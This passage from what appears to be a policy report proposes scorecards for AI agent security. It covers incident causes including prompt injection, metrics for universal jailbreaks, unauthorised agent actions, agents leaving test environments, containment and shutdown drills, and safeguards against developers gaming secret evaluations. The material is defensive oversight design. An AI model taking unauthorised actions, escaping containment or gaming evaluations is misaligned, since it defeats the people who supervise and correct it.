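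The scorecard also has to help the agency decide what to fix first. The incident log lists misread tasks as the cause of 11 of the 14 disclosures and prompt injection as the cause of one, with two unknown. Stronger filters against attackers would have prevented few of these. Having an employee approve each file before the assistant sends it could stop most of the errors. At 10,000 files a year and one minute per file, this would take about 167 hours a year. The agency should start with this check and with blocking access to protected addresses.

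Some figures can be used to check others. An error rate of 0.5% would mean 50 misdirected files among 10,000, with an interval of 6 to about 180. The estimate from the incident log is about 23 disclosures of all kinds. These are compatible, mainly because the first is so imprecise. If the agency ran 4,000 automated tasks and found 20 errors, the interval would narrow to about 31 to 77. Then probably either the log would be missing cases or the test tasks would be harder than real ones, and the agency would have a reason to investigate.

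### What changes for a supervisor of frontier developers

A supervisor of frontier developers has to compare several companies whose models serve many different customers. It can't use protected addresses as its success criterion, and it needs evidence about agents that developers use internally, before any customer sees them. Its version of the scorecard might look like this:

| The agency's metric | The supervisor's version | Possible source |
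|---|---|---|
| Resistance to bypass | Effort to find a universal jailbreak in each dangerous domain, with the same testers and access for every developer | Government test laboratories; evaluations under the EU code |
| Strength of the red team | Planted weaknesses that each developer's testers find | Testing agreements |
| Errors in normal use | Unauthorised actions per 1,000 agent runs, including internal runs | Information requests; voluntary disclosure |
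| Detection | Planted incidents that the developer notices within a day | Drills under an agreement |
| Time to contain | Time from the first alert that a person reviewed until no copy of the agent is still active | Incident reports under the EU code; raw logs |
| Time to verified repair | Time until a published jailbreak and its variations fail | Outside retests |
| Availability | Time the developer needs to shut down an entire model family in a drill | Drills under an agreement |
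| Wrongful disclosures | Serious incidents and near-misses, with the route of each | Incident reports and information requests |

All three state laws require large developers to send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set or agree a different reasonable schedule. These summaries are the closest existing source of data on internal agents. But the laws don't require a count of unauthorised actions, so a developer could describe its internal agents as low-risk without reporting how often they left a test environment.

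The supervisor also has to keep developers from tuning a model to its secret test requests. Under the EU code, signatories may not undermine external evaluations by storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. The supervisor could extend this rule to its own requests.

If each of four developers has only one or two serious incidents a year, the differences between their totals will mostly be due to chance. The supervisor can rank the developers by how well their systems resist the same attacks, but it will learn more about incidents from reading the file on each one than from comparing totals.

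### Common thresholds or a separate judgement for each system

A common threshold treats vendors equally, because every bidder knows the requirement in advance and an official under pressure can't easily lower it for a favoured company. It also saves work, because many agencies can rely on one expensive test. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard could serve as such a threshold for procurement.

A pass/fail threshold can give a false sense of precision. Suppose a product passes if at most 2 of 10 testers get a bypass within 40 hours. If each tester has a 10% chance of success, the product is strong but would still fail about 7% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the product is weak but would still pass about 17% of the time. With 30 testers and at most 6 successes allowed, the strong product would fail about 3% of the time and the weak one would pass about 2% of the time. At $200 an hour, the larger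 test costs up to $240,000 instead of $80,000, which is too much for most single agencies but reasonable if fifty of them share the result.

The OCC's focus on consequences suggests judging each system separately instead. But two officials may decide similar cases differently, and a company with good lawyers may get a more lenient result. A vendor also can't prepare for a requirement that it learns about only after the test.

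It is probably best for agencies to share definitions and minimum requirements, and for the body responsible for each system to set any stricter ones. All agencies would measure response times from the same starting points and reject products with a confirmed universal jailbreak. The benefits agency would add a rule that revealing a single protected address counts as a failure, and record its reasons before it sees any bids.
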